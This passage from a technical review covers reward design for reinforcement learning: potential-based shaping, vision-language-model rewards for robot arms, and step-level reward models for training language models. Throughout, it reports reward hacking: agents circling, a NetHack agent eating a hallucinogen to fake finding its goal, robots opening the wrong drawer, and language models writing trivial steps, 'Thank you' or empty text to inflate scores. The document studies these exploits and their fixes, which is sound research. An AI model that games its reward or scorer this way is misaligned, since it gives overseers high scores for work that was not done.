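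Suppose the agent has just picked up the key. It can open the door on its fifth step from now and reach the goal on its fifteenth, for a reward of 1. Holding the key earns 0.01 per step, so with the paper's discount of γ = 0.99, holding it forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Waiting one more step earns another 0.01 but reduces the value of later rewards by 1%, so waiting is better whenever heading for the door and the goal is worth less than 1.

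An agent that always reaches the goal should still carry on, because this is worth 1.15. But an agent that reaches the goal only half the time after opening the door gets 0.71, so it does better by waiting. The bonus therefore discourages an agent from practising the part of the task it has not yet learned. If the goal were 29 or more steps beyond the door, waiting would be better even for an agent that always reached it.

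To turn the bonuses into a potential, let Φ be 0 without the key, 0.2 with the key, 0.45 once the door is open, and 0 when the episode ends. Picking up the key now adds 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 to the reward. Each further step with the key subtracts 0.002, and opening the door adds 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.2455.

| From the moment the agent has the key | Task reward only | Generated bonuses | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
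| Hold the key forever | 0 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Carry on, always reach the goal | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Carry on, reach the goal half the time | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.23 |

The agent still receives an immediate reward for the key and the door. Every total in the last column is 0.2 below the task reward, so the advantage of carrying on over waiting is the same as before.

Some bonuses cannot be converted into differences of a potential. Another generated program gave a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Over a lap around a square with three steps on each side, this bonus adds up to 0.24. Without discounting, the differences of any potential would add up to zero over that lap, because it ends where it began.

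The model's own repair, made over three revisions, instead removed the bonus for holding the key, raised the bonus for opening the door to 0.3, and added a penalty for staying still for more than 60 steps. The final agent succeeded 99% of the time. This program still has no guarantee, and Wang and colleagues did not train any agent on a potential-based version for comparison.

### What the revisions contribute

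Wang and colleagues also tested whether the warnings were responsible for the improvement, by giving the model less information when it revised its programs.

| Information for the revision | Door Key, 8 × 8 | Key Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings about this program | 97.6% | 86.7% |

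Much of the gain came from the general list, and the further gain from the warnings could be due to chance. In another test, the model received a full description of the environment and the list of faults before writing its first program. Haiku's first programs for Door Key then reached 79.2%, and those of a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, reached 91.1%. Revision raised both averages, but none of the six comparisons (three models on two tasks) was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Writing three programs and keeping the best reached 92.3% on Door Key, close to the result with revision.

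The warnings can also be wrong. Two of the robot tasks reward running or hopping speed and have no definition of success, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The program therefore warned of reward hacking after every test, and the model removed bonuses that had been working. On the hopping task, agents trained this way averaged a return of 525, while agents trained on the ordinary reward for the same number of episodes averaged 882.

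### Tuning the numbers separately

A reward program contains ideas, such as "stay close to the object", and numbers that set how much each idea counts. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, found that language models are better at coming up with the ideas than at setting the numbers. When they ran Eureka, its results got worse during the search on 23% of the nine tasks in one benchmark. In three quarters of these cases the model had changed only the numbers, and on one task it kept switching between the same few settings.

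Their system has the model propose the parts of the reward and uses Bayesian optimization to choose the weights. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the weights tried so far and uses it to pick the next ones to test. The system also samples many programs and counts how often each part recurs, treating rare parts as uncertain. It drops duplicate programs before any training and gives more training runs to programs with uncertain parts.

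| Average success, equal number of training runs | 20 two-handed tasks | 6 ManiSkill2 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success measure as the only reward | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Human-written reward | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Text2Reward | 45.2% | 55.4% |
| Eureka | 46.6% | 44.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' system | 67.5% | 79.2% |

"Uncertain" here means only that the model's programs differ. If the model makes the same mistake about a task every time, the mistake will look certain because every program contains it. Rare parts can also be useful. Many were ideas that the human designers had not used, and removing the rare parts made the agent worse on a task with a robot hand. As in Eureka, the success measure still determines whether a reward is good.

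### Weights that change during training

Eureka trains each agent on a fixed reward. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards that a model revises while agents are learning. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, turned an instruction such as "avoid collisions" into weights for five hand-written features of the scene. The weighted sum of these features served as a potential, and the agents received its change from one step to the next on top of the task reward.

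In one task, three agents must each cover a different landmark. Without shaping, they succeeded in 74.4% of episodes. When the model set new shaping weights before every episode, success fell to 15.2%. Keeping the weights fixed for long phases raised it to 84.1%, and moving them only a fifth of the way towards the new values each time raised it to 86.7%.

The collapse more likely came from the agents' memory of old steps than from added terms that no longer cancel, which Keddouri and colleagues give as part of the cause. The weights changed only between episodes, so the terms still cancel within each episode, apart from any potential left in the last state. The learning algorithm, however, reuses steps from the last 5,000 episodes, each with its original reward. Suppose a move raises one feature by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1. Ignoring discounting, it earns 0.4 if the weights are 5 and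 1, and −0.4 if they are 1 and 5, so the memory can hold opposite rewards for the same move. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by recalculating every stored shaping reward whenever the potential changes, but none of the four conditions in Keddouri and colleagues' study does so. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), algorithms that do not reuse old steps avoid this mismatch, though a fast-changing potential can still disturb their value estimates.

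Old rewards may not be the whole explanation either. In single test runs, moving the weights halfway to their new values at each update ended at 85% success, while moving them only a tenth of the way ended at 42%. With a simpler learning algorithm, changing the weights before every episode lowered average success only from 80.0% to 75.2%. In a food-gathering task that agents almost never solved without shaping, they succeeded 95% of the time even with constantly changing weights. But the study has no comparison with fixed weights chosen by hand, so the gain may come from the hand-written features rather than from the language model.

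### An agent that hallucinated its goal

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), an early system that used a model's judgments as reward, shows a risk that potentials would not remove. Its agent played NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. The game describes events in short messages, such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model, compared pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play. A network turned these choices into a score for each message, which the agent received as reward whenever the message appeared. To stop the agent from collecting the same reward endlessly, the program reduced the score each time a message recurred within an episode.

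In the main test, agents trained only on the model's reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the game score itself.

In another task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, who lives more than five levels down. The agent received the model's reward plus a task reward of 50 for standing near the oracle. It succeeded about 30% of the time, although it almost never left the first level. The agent had learned to wait for a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then kill it and eat it. While the agent hallucinates, monsters look like other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the oracle.

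Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, probably because they did not survive long enough. With the model's reward added, the agent learned to survive, and the task reward then made the trick worthwhile. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the new agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

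The underlying fault was in the task reward, which counted a hallucinated oracle as a real one. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the task reward, including any that exploit such a mistake. A better potential could help an agent find such an exploit sooner.

### What a potential cannot express

Hounwanou and colleagues ask designers who do not use a potential to justify their choice. One justification is wanting to change which behaviour is best. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens a cabinet by pulling either the handle or the edge of the door. If both ways are equally fast, they are equally good under a reward for opening the cabinet, and adding any potential leaves them equally good. A penalty for touching the edge breaks the tie because it does not cancel out over the episode.

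Ma and colleagues tested such a preference with a simulated humanoid. A person described how it should run, and the model revised the reward to match. The resulting agent ran more slowly than the one with the highest F but had a steadier gait, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it. Similarly, when Klissarov and colleagues added to the prompt that agents should maximize their gold, the agent collected about twice as much.

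A potential also has to be added to a task reward, and some tasks have none. Xie and colleagues used only generated rewards to train simulated robots in six behaviours, such as doing a backflip and waving a leg, and judged success by watching videos. The robots succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts. The first instruction to "lie down" did not specify which way up the robot should be, and a person had to correct the result.

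The other justification is that a potential may give too little guidance, for example to an agent that learns from whole episodes and has never reached the goal. A single bonus of 0.2 for the key raises the total reward of every episode in which the agent finds it, so the agent learns to pick up the key. But the bonus stays in the return, so it can favour a detour to get the key even if the task doesn't need it.

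### Direct comparisons

Few experiments compare generated rewards with potentials, and most of those, including the comparisons for PRM4RL and Q-shaping, also change something else. The most controlled evidence is PRM4RL's test of the same progress program as a reward and as a potential, in which the potential did better.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues report better results from a plain switch between rewards than from one smoothed with a potential. In a simulated cabinet task, their agents began with a reward that gave frequent bonuses and then switched to one closer to the real task. With the plain switch, the average success rate over eight runs peaked at 39% and ended at 16%. With the smoothed switch, it peaked at 31% and ended at 4%.

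That potential was the agent's own early value estimates, not a foundation model's. If the agent also kept those estimates in its critic, shaping counted them twice, because shaping with a potential is like adding it to the initial values. The rewards in this test came from a prepared set, not a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model's progress estimates would work as a potential.

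## Robot policies trained against a model's score: what they learn to exploit

Most of the generated rewards described so far were used in simulators, where the designer could also measure success. Physical robots often lack such a measure, so designers use a vision-language model's score of the camera images as the whole reward. Before trusting this reward, they usually check that the model scores successes above failures and that the robot succeeds more often during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues showed in *CRITICHACK* (October 2026) that a reward can pass both checks while the robot learns to act on the wrong object.

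### The wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. Luo and colleagues count a failed attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. In most other failures, the robot makes little progress.

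The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts, and another 14.1% were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO for about 5,000 attempts. After each one, the reward model Robometer received eight frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success was the only reward. Robometer also outputs a progress estimate, but they did not use it in this experiment. In comparison runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer was actually open, on a scale from 0 to 1.

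| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |

Wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points under true completion, which is within the margin of error of 3.6 points. Under Robometer, they rose by at least 9.2 points in every run. Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave similar results. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than true completion, a gap that would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 cases.

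Robometer's gain in success is also smaller than it seems, because about half of it came from attempts in which the robot opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one. Successes in which the robot left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points with Robometer, compared with 10.8 points with true completion.

Luo and colleagues also trained a second starting policy with Robometer, using a different drawer layout, and compared the same test attempts before and after training over five runs. Most of the new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously failed in other ways. Of those attempts, 189 became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training had mostly replaced attempts that got nowhere with attempts that opened a drawer, often the wrong one.

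Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical robot arm without further training. They tested three policies for each reward, 40 times each, and the starting policy 120 times.

| Policy on the physical robot | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has an uncertainty range of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clear even though its size is uncertain. The two success rates are too close to tell apart, so a designer who looked only at success would have had no reason to prefer either reward.

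### How the reward passed the accuracy check

Robometer separated the starting policy's successes from its failures well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.850. But it was barely better than guessing at separating successes from wrong-object failures, with a ROC-AUC of 0.539.

The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of the starting policy's failures. The other 83% were easy to recognize, with a ROC-AUC of 0.914 against successes. The average is

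0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The overall ROC-AUC would have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success. With the second drawer layout, Robometer tended to score wrong-object failures above successes (ROC-AUC 0.372), yet the overall ROC-AUC was 0.813.

Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low error in a learned reward does not ensure low regret, which is the shortfall in true reward when a policy is optimized for the learned one. Suppose a model scores every success at 1 and every failure at 0, except that it also gives 1 to attempts in which the robot opens the wrong drawer. If those attempts make up 1% of the test recordings, the model's average error is 0.01, but a policy that always opens the wrong drawer gets the highest possible score and never succeeds.

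To find out what affects Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02, so the scores depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. The scores reflected whether a drawer had opened, but not whether it was the correct one.

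Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) did include mismatched instructions in Robometer's training, pairing recordings with instructions from other tasks and labeling these pairs as zero progress. Luo and colleagues recommend adding recordings of the robot performing the same action on another object in the same scene.

### When an exploit grows

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that stays close to the starting policy. Suppose training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's behavior has moved from the old. The best solution multiplies the probability of each possible attempt by

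e^(score/β)

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

If β is large, the penalty is strong and the policy changes little. In that case e^(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β. Averaging over all attempts with the same outcome, such as opening the wrong drawer, gives

new share ≈ old share × [1 + (outcome's mean score − overall mean score)/β].

An outcome therefore becomes more common when its mean score is above the overall mean. The table applies the formula to the starting policy's attempts with β = 5.

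| Outcome | Share before | Mean Robometer score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 18.3% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 14.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | about 0.18 | 66.8% |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |

Wrong-object failures score slightly below successes but still become more common, because the many low-scoring failures pull the average down to 0.32, below the score of wrong-object failures. A reward can therefore be unsafe to optimize even if it ranks successes highest.

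The formula describes only changes in how often the policy does what it already does, while training can also create new behavior. To test the formula, Luo and colleagues chose β so that the predicted gain in Robometer's score matched the measured gain. The formula then predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over eight runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points.

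When β is small, the highest-scoring attempts dominate and the average matters less. Luo and colleagues observed this in a more limited kind of training, where the policy stayed fixed and the program learned only which of 24 random noise sequences to feed it. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that would have alerted the designer.

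### Predicting the exploit before training

The growth rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance on a second task. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy picked a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy more often would mean stacking the red cube less often. The average score of decoy stacks should therefore be compared with that of correct stacks rather than that of all attempts.

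Robometer tended to score a stack higher when the cube came from the second of two positions. With a nearly red decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, so training on the score was expected to produce more wrong stacks. Over three training runs, they rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the policy was trained on true success instead, wrong stacks disappeared.

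With the two cubes swapped, the rule predicted no increase in wrong stacks, and Robometer training reduced them from 18% to zero. The training did the same in a third setup, where the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave the blue decoy low scores, and because the policy chose the same position for both colors, the combined scores favored the red cube's position.

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that a designer can run before training:

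1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Sort the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, using the simulator or a person who watches the videos.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its prediction was correct in all nine of the studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy, and they made seven of those predictions before training. All nine studies used the drawer or the stacking task.

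The check works only if the designer thinks of the exploit in advance and knows which attempts compete with it. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. A designer who compared wrong stacks with all attempts would have rejected the reward, even though it removed the wrong stacks.

Stopping training early limits the damage but does not prevent it. With the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures were already 0.7 points higher after a quarter of the training, and the gap grew at every later measurement, reaching 3.8 points at the end.

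### Putting the other objects back

To fix the reward, Luo and colleagues changed the pictures that Robometer receives. After each attempt, the program uses the stored simulator states to return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, then renders the frames again. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new pictures show that drawer in its original position. Robometer's average score for wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still averaged 0.61.

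Training on these scores raised the policies' success rate on the drawer task by 14.1 points. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, again within the margin of error. On the physical robot, 10.8% of the policies' attempts were wrong-object failures. In the stacking setup where Robometer had encouraged the exploit, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared.

Rendering the frames again without moving anything did not help, so the benefit came from putting the objects back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if another object had moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training under this rule reduced successes to 25 of 512.

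Re-rendering requires a simulator during training and a list of the objects named in the instruction. Another remedy requires labels. With the second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labeled as successes or failures, and used the classifier's output as the reward. Success rose by 15.8 points without an increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no further benefit.

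### Would a potential have helped?

Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to stand still near a goal, but it could not have done the same for the incentive to open the wrong drawer, because Robometer's score was the only definition of the goal in this experiment.

Suppose the robot receives no task reward, only shaping terms that use Robometer's score as the potential Φ. If the final potential is zero, these terms cancel to −Φ(starting state) whatever the robot does, so every policy earns the same return and the robot cannot learn the task from this reward. A critic that has not yet learned about the last step may still push the policy towards high scores for a while, but this push fades once the critic learns that the last step subtracts the score again.

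If the program keeps the final potential, then, ignoring discounting, the total is the final score minus a constant. Opening the wrong drawer therefore has the same advantage over getting nowhere as it did when the final score was the reward.

The next table shows both cases, using the mean scores from the drawer task, an assumed starting score of 0.05, and no discounting.

| What the robot receives | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
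|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Differences, final potential zero | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Differences, final potential kept | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 1 for success, plus differences with final potential zero | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the last row, a task reward sets the goal. The average over the starting policy's attempts is about 0.12, so under the growth rule successes become more common and wrong-object failures less common. This happens even though Robometer's scores are as wrong as before. The high score for the upper drawer could still slow learning.

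One of Luo and colleagues' comparison rewards was a difference of potentials with the final potential kept. For the second drawer layout, the robot's reward at each step was the change in the middle drawer's true opening, so the total was the final opening minus the initial one. Success rose by 13.3 points and wrong-object failures did not increase, because the potential directly measured what the task required.

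A potential can therefore guide an agent only towards a goal that something else defines. Designers use models such as Robometer mainly when they have no other definition of success, and shaping can do the least to protect the goal then. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots in this situation in *SOLE-R1*. They tried potential-based shaping but decided that the absolute score was sufficient.

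### A success test that the wrong drawer passes

In their own training with Robometer, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues define success separately from progress, but the same model estimates both. At each step the robot receives a reward equal to the progress estimate minus 1. Once the model's success probability exceeds 0.6, the robot receives 0 and the episode ends. This avoids rewarding the robot for standing still, because waiting in a state with a progress estimate of 0.9 gives −0.1 per step, while finishing gives 0.

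The goal, however, is now to pass the success test. Luo and colleagues applied the test to 4,464 recorded drawer attempts, and 89% of the wrong-object failures passed, compared with 73% of the successes. Attempts on the wrong drawer also passed sooner, after an average of 236 of 300 steps, compared with 295 for successes. A robot that opens the wrong drawer is therefore more likely to end the episode, and it stops losing reward earlier.

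Three training runs on the recipe's total reward raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1. Replacing the progress estimates with a correct potential would not have fixed this, because the policies best at passing the test would have stayed the same, and some of them open the wrong drawer.

The recipe has also worked well on a physical robot, where Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer's scores to raise success on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of training. With scores from RoboReward, success reached only 55%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. They explain that RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode and reinforced the mistake, while the robot trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object. The contrast with the drawer task fits the stacking results, where moving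 the same two cubes determined whether Robometer's scores encouraged or eliminated the exploit.

### Other robots, other scores

Schroeder and colleagues give broader evidence, from 40 tasks. Their robots started with random actions, and the only reward was a model's progress estimate, scaled and clipped. With the team's own model, SOLE-R1, the robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro.

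Schroeder and colleagues compared the highest progress each model reported with the robot's actual progress. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed by reporting high progress for robots that had not done the task. SOLE-R1 usually detected that a robot had failed, but its scores were sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from. When they trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on expert recordings and reversed copies of them, robots exploited it much more often, because it gave high scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal. Training on recordings of realistic failures therefore seems to make a score harder to exploit.

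*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more extreme case. In the Assemble-Nut task, the reward from a vision-language model rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. The model had often reported success too early, and the policy learned to produce the scenes that triggered these reports.

Such mistakes also occur in models built for robots. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it should have placed it on. In another recording, the robot did open a drawer but received only 2 out of 5. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared reward models with people's rankings of real robot attempts. One attempt moved an object to a new place but knocked over a bowl on the way. As Liang, Lin and colleagues summarize the finding, the models gave too much reward to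 behavior that people had rejected and that was unsafe or only looked like the task.

A poor score can also make a policy worse without any clear exploit. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that succeeded in 55.6% of simulated attempts and trained it further, using several models' progress scores as the reward.

| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
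| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer-4B | 57.4% |
| Wu, Yuan and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and most of the gaps are only a few points, so the order could change with more runs. The table also reports only success, which rose along with wrong-object failures on the drawer task.

Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that a score must be more accurate the harder it is optimized, so selecting recordings requires a less accurate score than training a policy to maximize it. But selecting recordings by score can still make a policy worse. Wu, Yuan and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, without further training, to score 60 recordings per task from physical robots, then trained each policy to imitate the high-scoring recordings. Success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 5 to 57 of 60 attempts,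 but success at opening a drawer fell from 28 to 11. When they used scores from their own progress model instead, success at opening the drawer rose to 37.

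## Step scores in the training of language models

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example to solve mathematics problems, and a second model can score the agent's progress here too. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token or, in a coarser description, a whole step of reasoning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the only randomness is in the agent's choice of words, and that programs usually leave out discounting (γ = 1) because every response ends. The task reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the agent learns as little from a failed attempt as it does in Door Key.

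A process reward model scores each step of a response, while an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole response. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish two meanings of a step score. It can indicate whether the step is correct, which people judged for the PRM800K dataset, or it can estimate the chance of a correct final answer. To label steps with this chance, a program has a language model finish the solution many times from each step and calculates the share of correct answers. A step that only restates the question can score well in both senses, because it contains no error and leaves the chance of success unchanged.

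### Paying by the step

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the usual objective for step-level training as the sum of the step scores. Suppose one response consists of ten trivial steps, each scored 0.9, and never reaches an answer. Another solves the problem in three real steps, each scored 0.8 because the scoring model is less sure of them. The table compares five ways of turning these scores into a reward. The last row assumes a score of 0.5 for the question alone and 0 once the response has ended.

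| Reward | Ten trivial steps, no answer | Three real steps, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Sum after capping scores at 0.85 and subtracting 0.85 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Lowest step score | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 for a correct answer | 0 | 1 |
| 1 for a correct answer, plus differences of scores | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Summing the step scores rewards long responses made of safe steps. Capping the scores or taking the lowest one removes the reward for length, but the empty response still scores higher than the solution because its steps contain nothing that could be wrong. The solution scores higher only under the rewards that include whether the answer is correct.

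*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports this kind of exploitation, in which agents repeated unnecessary steps to collect more reward. It proposes two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip caps the scores as in the second row, so that most steps get 0 and only poor ones lose reward. Delta gives each step the difference between adjacent scores, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps.

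### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced the problem to summing the step scores. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three small Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. In one of their examples, the agent planned its solution in three steps and then made mistakes in carrying it out. The reward model gave the planning steps positive scores and the mistakes negative ones. Summing the scores made planning more likely and solving less likely, so the agent learned to plan without solving anything.

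Their alternative is to judge a response by its worst step. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, summing credits the first step with 1.9, the total of its own score and all later ones. Taking the minimum gives −0.5 to the worst step and to the two steps that led to it, and 0 to the last step. In practice, the program multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score, then adds up the results as usual.

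Training with summed step scores collapsed at step 25, and the average benchmark score fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by step 80. When the minimum step score was used instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The next table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with AMC23 separate from the other four benchmarks because it has only 40 problems.

| Reward | AMC23 | Average of four other benchmarks |
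|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Checked answers only | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Step scores only, minimum | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| Step scores, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 82.5% | 46.0% |

Step scores alone did about as well as checked answers, and agents trained with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The mixture's lead on this model comes almost entirely from nine problems in AMC23. On the other two models, the mixture led by an average of 2 to 4 points across the five benchmarks, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the headline result.

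Using the minimum only delayed the exploitation. At training step 270, the agent trained on step scores alone began to earn higher scores while its accuracy dropped sharply, because it had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The table does not show this drop because Cheng, Qiao and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint. The reward model scores each step using only the response up to that step, so its scores could not account for the missing solution that should have followed. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this exploitation.

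In another variant, the program compared each step's score with the average step score of other responses to the same problem. This penalized responses with many steps, so the agent learned to put everything into one very long step.

### Other exploits

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found similar behavior. Agents trained against a scorer built from human labels learned to give empty or nonsensical responses. With a different scorer, those responses disappeared, but the agents began writing their full solutions as a single long step.

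*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using only step scores as reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the paper attributes about 43% of the gain in score to style. Rewarding the last step score from one scorer encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning. Rewarding the lowest step score from the other encouraged minimal text with too little substance to contain errors, as the example of the ten trivial steps would predict. Such a small model could solve few of these problems before training, so the experiment shows that a model can reach high scores without learning, but not that a capable agent would lose its ability.

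*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) provides better evidence of a decline. The agent's success rate rose and then fell while the process reward kept increasing. The scorer had learned from 10,000 recorded attempts, and the agent had moved too far from the behavior in those recordings. Training several scorers on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together.

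### Progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it changes the chance that a separate policy, the prover, would succeed if it took over the unfinished solution. If the prover would succeed in 30% of attempts before a step and 50% after it, the step scores 0.2. Restating the question scores about 0. When they instead used the prover's chance of success itself as the reward, with a strong prover, agents learned to do nothing but rephrase the question, because the prover could succeed from there.

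How useful the scores are depends on the prover. If the agent serves as its own prover, the scores add nothing, since training on outcomes already compares each action with the agent's average. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step, so its chance of success hardly changes. Setlur and colleagues suggest a prover that makes K attempts with the original policy and keeps the best one. Suppose a step raises a single attempt's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2. For K = 4, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises from 0.34 to 0.59, which makes the step easier to recognize. For K = 32, it rises only from 0.97 to nearly 1.

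Running the prover after every step would take a lot of computation, so a trained network predicts the changes instead. In tests on mathematics problems with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, agents trained with these predictions added to the outcome reward were more than 7% more accurate than agents trained on outcome rewards alone, and needed a fifth to a sixth as much experience. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover even for the larger agent.

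With exact values, the changes over a whole solution would sum to the final outcome minus the prover's chance at the start. Adding all of them to the return, with weight α, would therefore multiply the outcome reward by 1 + α and subtract a constant, which leaves the best policy the same. But the training rule weights each step by

agent's chance of success after the step + α × (change in the prover's chance),

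and leaves out the later changes that would cancel this one. Suppose α = 1, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time after starting with algebra and 70% after starting with a diagram. If algebra lowers the prover's chance by 0.1 and the diagram raises it by 0.1, the weights are 0.7 and 0.8, and training favors the worse start. The goal is therefore not strictly protected. But if the rule did include the later changes, the scores would only act as a baseline, like shaping in learning from whole episodes, and could not direct exploration.

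### TIPS and the probability of the right answer

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use a potential for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. An episode consists of turns, in each of which the agent reasons, sends a query and receives passages. After each turn, a teacher model calculates the probability of the correct answer given all the text so far. The potential Φ is the logarithm of that probability, summed over all acceptable answers, and the turn earns

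α[Φ(after the turn) − Φ(before the turn)].

If a search raises the probability from 5% to 20%, Φ rises by 1.39, and with α = 0.15 the reward for the turn is 0.21. The reward for a correct final answer is 1. The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent, which the program typically replaces with a newer copy every 200 training steps. Scoring makes each training step take 16% to 18% longer.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B to compare TIPS with PPO on seven sets of questions. Exact match is the share of answers identical to an accepted one, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

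| | PPO | TIPS | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, average | 37.3% | 41.7% | about 11.8% |
| F1, average | 45.1% | 51.2% | about 13.6% |
| Exact match, TriviaQA | 63.7% | 64.3% | 0.9% |
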